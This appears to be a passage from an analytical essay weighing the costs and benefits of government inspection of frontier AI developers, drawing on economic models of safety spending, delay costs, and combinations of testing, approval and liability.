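Jones then ran the model 10 million times with random values, including extinction risks between zero and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

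Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts one per cent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year, over 600 times the cost of the $500 million programme. Jones told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the paper's inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which at $10 million per life is worth only about $33,000 per person. The model seems to include ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost.

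The same problem affects Jones's test for when to spend nothing. Spending should be zero if ξ × T × W is less than 1, where ξ is the share of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates, T is the number of years, and W is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending looks well worth it. If the cost also covers all ten years, T drops out and the product is 0.3, so the best amount to spend is zero.

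Spending a large share of GDP is worthwhile only if the risk is higher, or the spending more effective, than in Jones's baseline. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk by 1.25 percentage points, a benefit worth $125,000 a person at a cost of $85,000 a person.

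Shulman and Thornley argue more generally that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments should not rely on the value of future generations, because that argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. The case for inspection doesn't depend on that argument either. If an accident would kill all 340 million Americans, the loss at $10 million per life is $3.4 quadrillion, and a $500 million programme breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of such an accident by about 1 in 7 million.

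### Whether inspectors would reduce the risk

Jones had no data on how much risk a dollar of safety spending removes, and no such data exist for AI inspectors either. The reduction in risk is the product of three numbers: the yearly chance that a developer is heading for an accident, the chance that inspectors notice, and the chance that their warning prevents it. If the yearly chance is 0.5%, inspectors who notice one problem in five and get half of those fixed would lower the risk by 0.05 percentage points, which is enough to break even.

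If inspectors can't tell a safe design from an unsafe one, inspection reduces the risk by close to zero and has almost no benefit. Yudkowsky's challenge to name one enforceable rule that would help was a version of this objection. Inspection could even increase the risk, since a company might release a model more widely because inspectors had approved it, or a spy among the inspectors might steal it. This objection is more damaging than any estimate of inspectors' wages, because spending more on ineffective inspectors would only waste more money.

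But inspectors can prevent some accidents without judging the whole design. They can check whether a safety switch like the one that failed at OpenAI works, whether a supposedly offline computer can reach the internet, and whether anyone responds to an alarm. If the yearly risk were 1% and four-fifths of it came from design flaws that no inspector could recognise, preventing a quarter of the remaining accidents would still lower the risk by 0.05 percentage points.

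This supports inspecting security and procedures more than it supports Hibbard's licence. Embedded inspectors who review every design decision would spend much of their time on problems they are least able to judge. A regulator could start with the checks inspectors know how to do and add more as researchers develop better tests.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing can still be worth its cost when so much is at stake. If inspection has a 5% chance of lowering the yearly risk by one percentage point, and otherwise does nothing, the expected reduction is 0.05 percentage points. The $500 million programme would then break even under the first rule.

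Winter and Bullock would use that argument to defend only some forms of inspection, though. They want governments to spend almost without limit on expertise, information and testing, but to avoid measures that slow innovation. They support audits, which they think would place little burden on companies, and oppose licensing that would allow only systems already proven safe.

### The cost of delayed benefits

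So far the break-even condition includes only what developers pay. Inspection could also delay uses of AI that may save lives. *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (Levine, 2025) examines what Americans might forgo because of the hundreds of AI bills that state and local lawmakers have proposed. Estimates of compliance costs leave out losses such as a delayed medicine, because nobody is charged for them.

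The loss from delay could be far larger than the inspectors' wages. About 60 million people die each year. If future AI systems would prevent 1% of those deaths, they would save about 1,600 lives a day. In the earlier comparison with China, having one inspector for every ten designers caused a delay of about four days. If medical progress were also delayed by four days, about 6,600 people would die who would otherwise have lived. At $10 million per life, that loss is $66 billion, more than 130 times the programme's yearly cost.

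Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how many people the accident would kill. To save 6,600 lives on average, inspection would have to lower the total chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people by 6.6 percentage points. For an accident that kills everyone in the world, lowering the chance by about 1 in 1.2 million would be enough. Two people who agree about all the costs can therefore still disagree about the rule, if one worries mainly about extinction and the other about serious but limited accidents.

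In a related earlier paper, Jones found that if AI makes people live longer, taking a fairly large risk to get it can be worthwhile. The 2025 model leaves this out because it is about how much to spend on safety, not whether to build AI.

The four-day calculation probably overstates the loss from inspecting frontier developers. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models during the delay. New drugs would still need years of trials, so a better model that arrives four days late may not delay them by four days. A regulator could also let researchers use a model for medicine before its wider release.

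Safety rules for nuclear power may have caused deaths. Winter and Bullock write that regulatory barriers to nuclear power have probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, because fossil fuel plants generated the electricity instead. The estimate depends on how many more reactors companies would have built under lighter rules, and researchers disagree about how much of the rise in nuclear costs came from regulation. Still, a regulator that counts only the accidents it prevents will miss such deaths.

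### How rules change over time

A programme that justifies its $500 million cost today may become more expensive. If its cost grew by 10% a year, it would reach $1.3 billion after ten years, and the break-even reduction in the probability of a $1 trillion accident would rise from 0.05 to 0.13 percentage points. Winter and Bullock argue that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect, so a government that starts with the wrong one may be stuck with it. Officials have an interest in keeping their jobs, and companies that have already paid to comply may want to keep the rules as an obstacle to new competitors. If the industry captures the regulator, the public could also end up paying for inspectors who no longer find much.

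Governments can scale back inspection, though it can take decades. The NRC and the Federal Reserve are both cutting back, and Congress has abolished whole regulators. The board that set airline fares and routes closed in 1985, after more than 40 years. Congress could make an AI inspection law easier to reverse by giving it an expiry date, so that lawmakers would have to review the inspectors' findings before renewing it.

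Waiting to regulate also risks excessive rules, because a serious accident could lead to much harsher ones. Winter and Bullock warn that a government without enough expertise might regulate severely and incompetently once it felt it had to act. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC issued no new operating licences for nearly a year. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months after the second crash.

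Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011, after a nuclear accident in Japan, and the rest by April 2023. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated in 2019 that replacing this nuclear power, mostly with electricity from coal and gas, caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. People who worry about losing a technology's benefits therefore have a reason to want accidents prevented.

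Suppose inspection delays AI's benefits by four days, while a major accident would lead governments to halt development for two years. Inspection then saves time on average if it lowers the total chance of such an accident by more than 4 / 730, or about 0.55 percentage points. The two-year halt is only a guess. The break-in at Hugging Face did not lead the government to stop AI development, so a long ban would probably require a much worse accident.

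### Combining tests, approval and liability

Governments could also try to get more safety per dollar by choosing the right combination of rules. According to Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI*, three economists noticed that new regulatory frameworks tended to emphasise one approach, such as banning risky uses, requiring tests or making developers pay for harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) compares these approaches using a model.

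In the model, a developer chooses how novel to make an AI system. A more novel system is more useful, but its harm to society is harder to predict. The developer can sell it to everyone at once, or try it on a small group first and then decide whether to release it. The developer suffers the same harm as any household but ignores the harm to everyone else.

Suppose a developer could bring in $1,000 by selling a system to 99 households, and the system would harm the developer and each household equally. The developer will release it as long as its own share of the harm is below $1,000, but society gains only if the harm to each of the 100 parties is below $10. If each share is between $10 and $1,000, the developer sells a system that does more harm than good.

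Approval after a test would block such a system, but Guerreiro and colleagues found that approval alone isn't enough. A system that passes can still do up to $10 of harm to each household, and because the developer ignores that harm when choosing what to build, it makes the system more novel, and riskier, than society would want. Requiring tests without making the developer pay for harm also leads to excessive risk, and leaves the developer free to release a harmful system after testing it.

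Making the developer pay for all the harm would solve the problem in this model, because the developer would then face the same costs as society. But real companies can't pay unlimited damages. A developer worth $10 billion could cover at most 1% of a $1 trillion loss. This limit gives the developer a reason to gamble by releasing an untested system to everyone, because it keeps the profit if the system is safe and others bear most of the loss if it isn't.

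Compulsory testing removes that gamble. Once the test reveals the harm, even limited liability makes the developer withdraw a bad system, because the damages would use up all its revenue. Combining testing with liability therefore comes close to the best possible outcome when tests are cheap. The main cost in the model is the sales the developer misses during the test. For a system that would sell for two years, a one-month test takes up about 4% of that time. The result is only close to the best because this delay is wasted on systems with little risk.

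A later version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) favours approval over liability. In this version, developers may be more optimistic than society, and the regulator can't observe what they believe. In the example, suppose society expects $20 of harm to each party and the developer expects $5. The developer expects total harm of $500, so it would release the system even if it had to pay for all the harm, whereas society expects $2,000. A tax set in advance could correct for the difference only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and developers would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less.

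The best policy in the later version has two stages. The regulator first either allows the developer to release the system or requires a test with a limited number of users. It then uses the test results to approve or block a full release. In the model, this policy achieves the best outcome even if developers have limited liability. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a real example of such a test.

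The two results differ partly because developers in the later version no longer choose how novel to make the system. That choice was why approval was not enough in the 2023 version. Real developers choose what to build and may also be too optimistic, so a government would probably need both approval and liability. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to this among the federal proposals, since it would combine liability with government power to block dangerous models.

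Both versions assume better tests than AI inspectors can currently run. In the 2023 model, trying the system on a tiny group reveals exactly how harmful it is. The later version leaves some doubt after the trial, but it values every outcome using the regulator's beliefs, so it can't measure the loss when the regulator is too cautious or too relaxed. Neither result helps much with accidents that happen during the test or while the developer is using the system internally. If a release can't be reversed, the best policy in the later model is to skip the trial and allow or forbid the system on the evidence the regulator already has.

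The 2026 version leaves out any fixed cost of testing. Guerreiro and colleagues note that if it were included, developers would neither test nor release some systems. A fixed cost would hardly affect what Anthropic builds, but a developer of Minimax's size might abandon a project that would have turned out to be safe.
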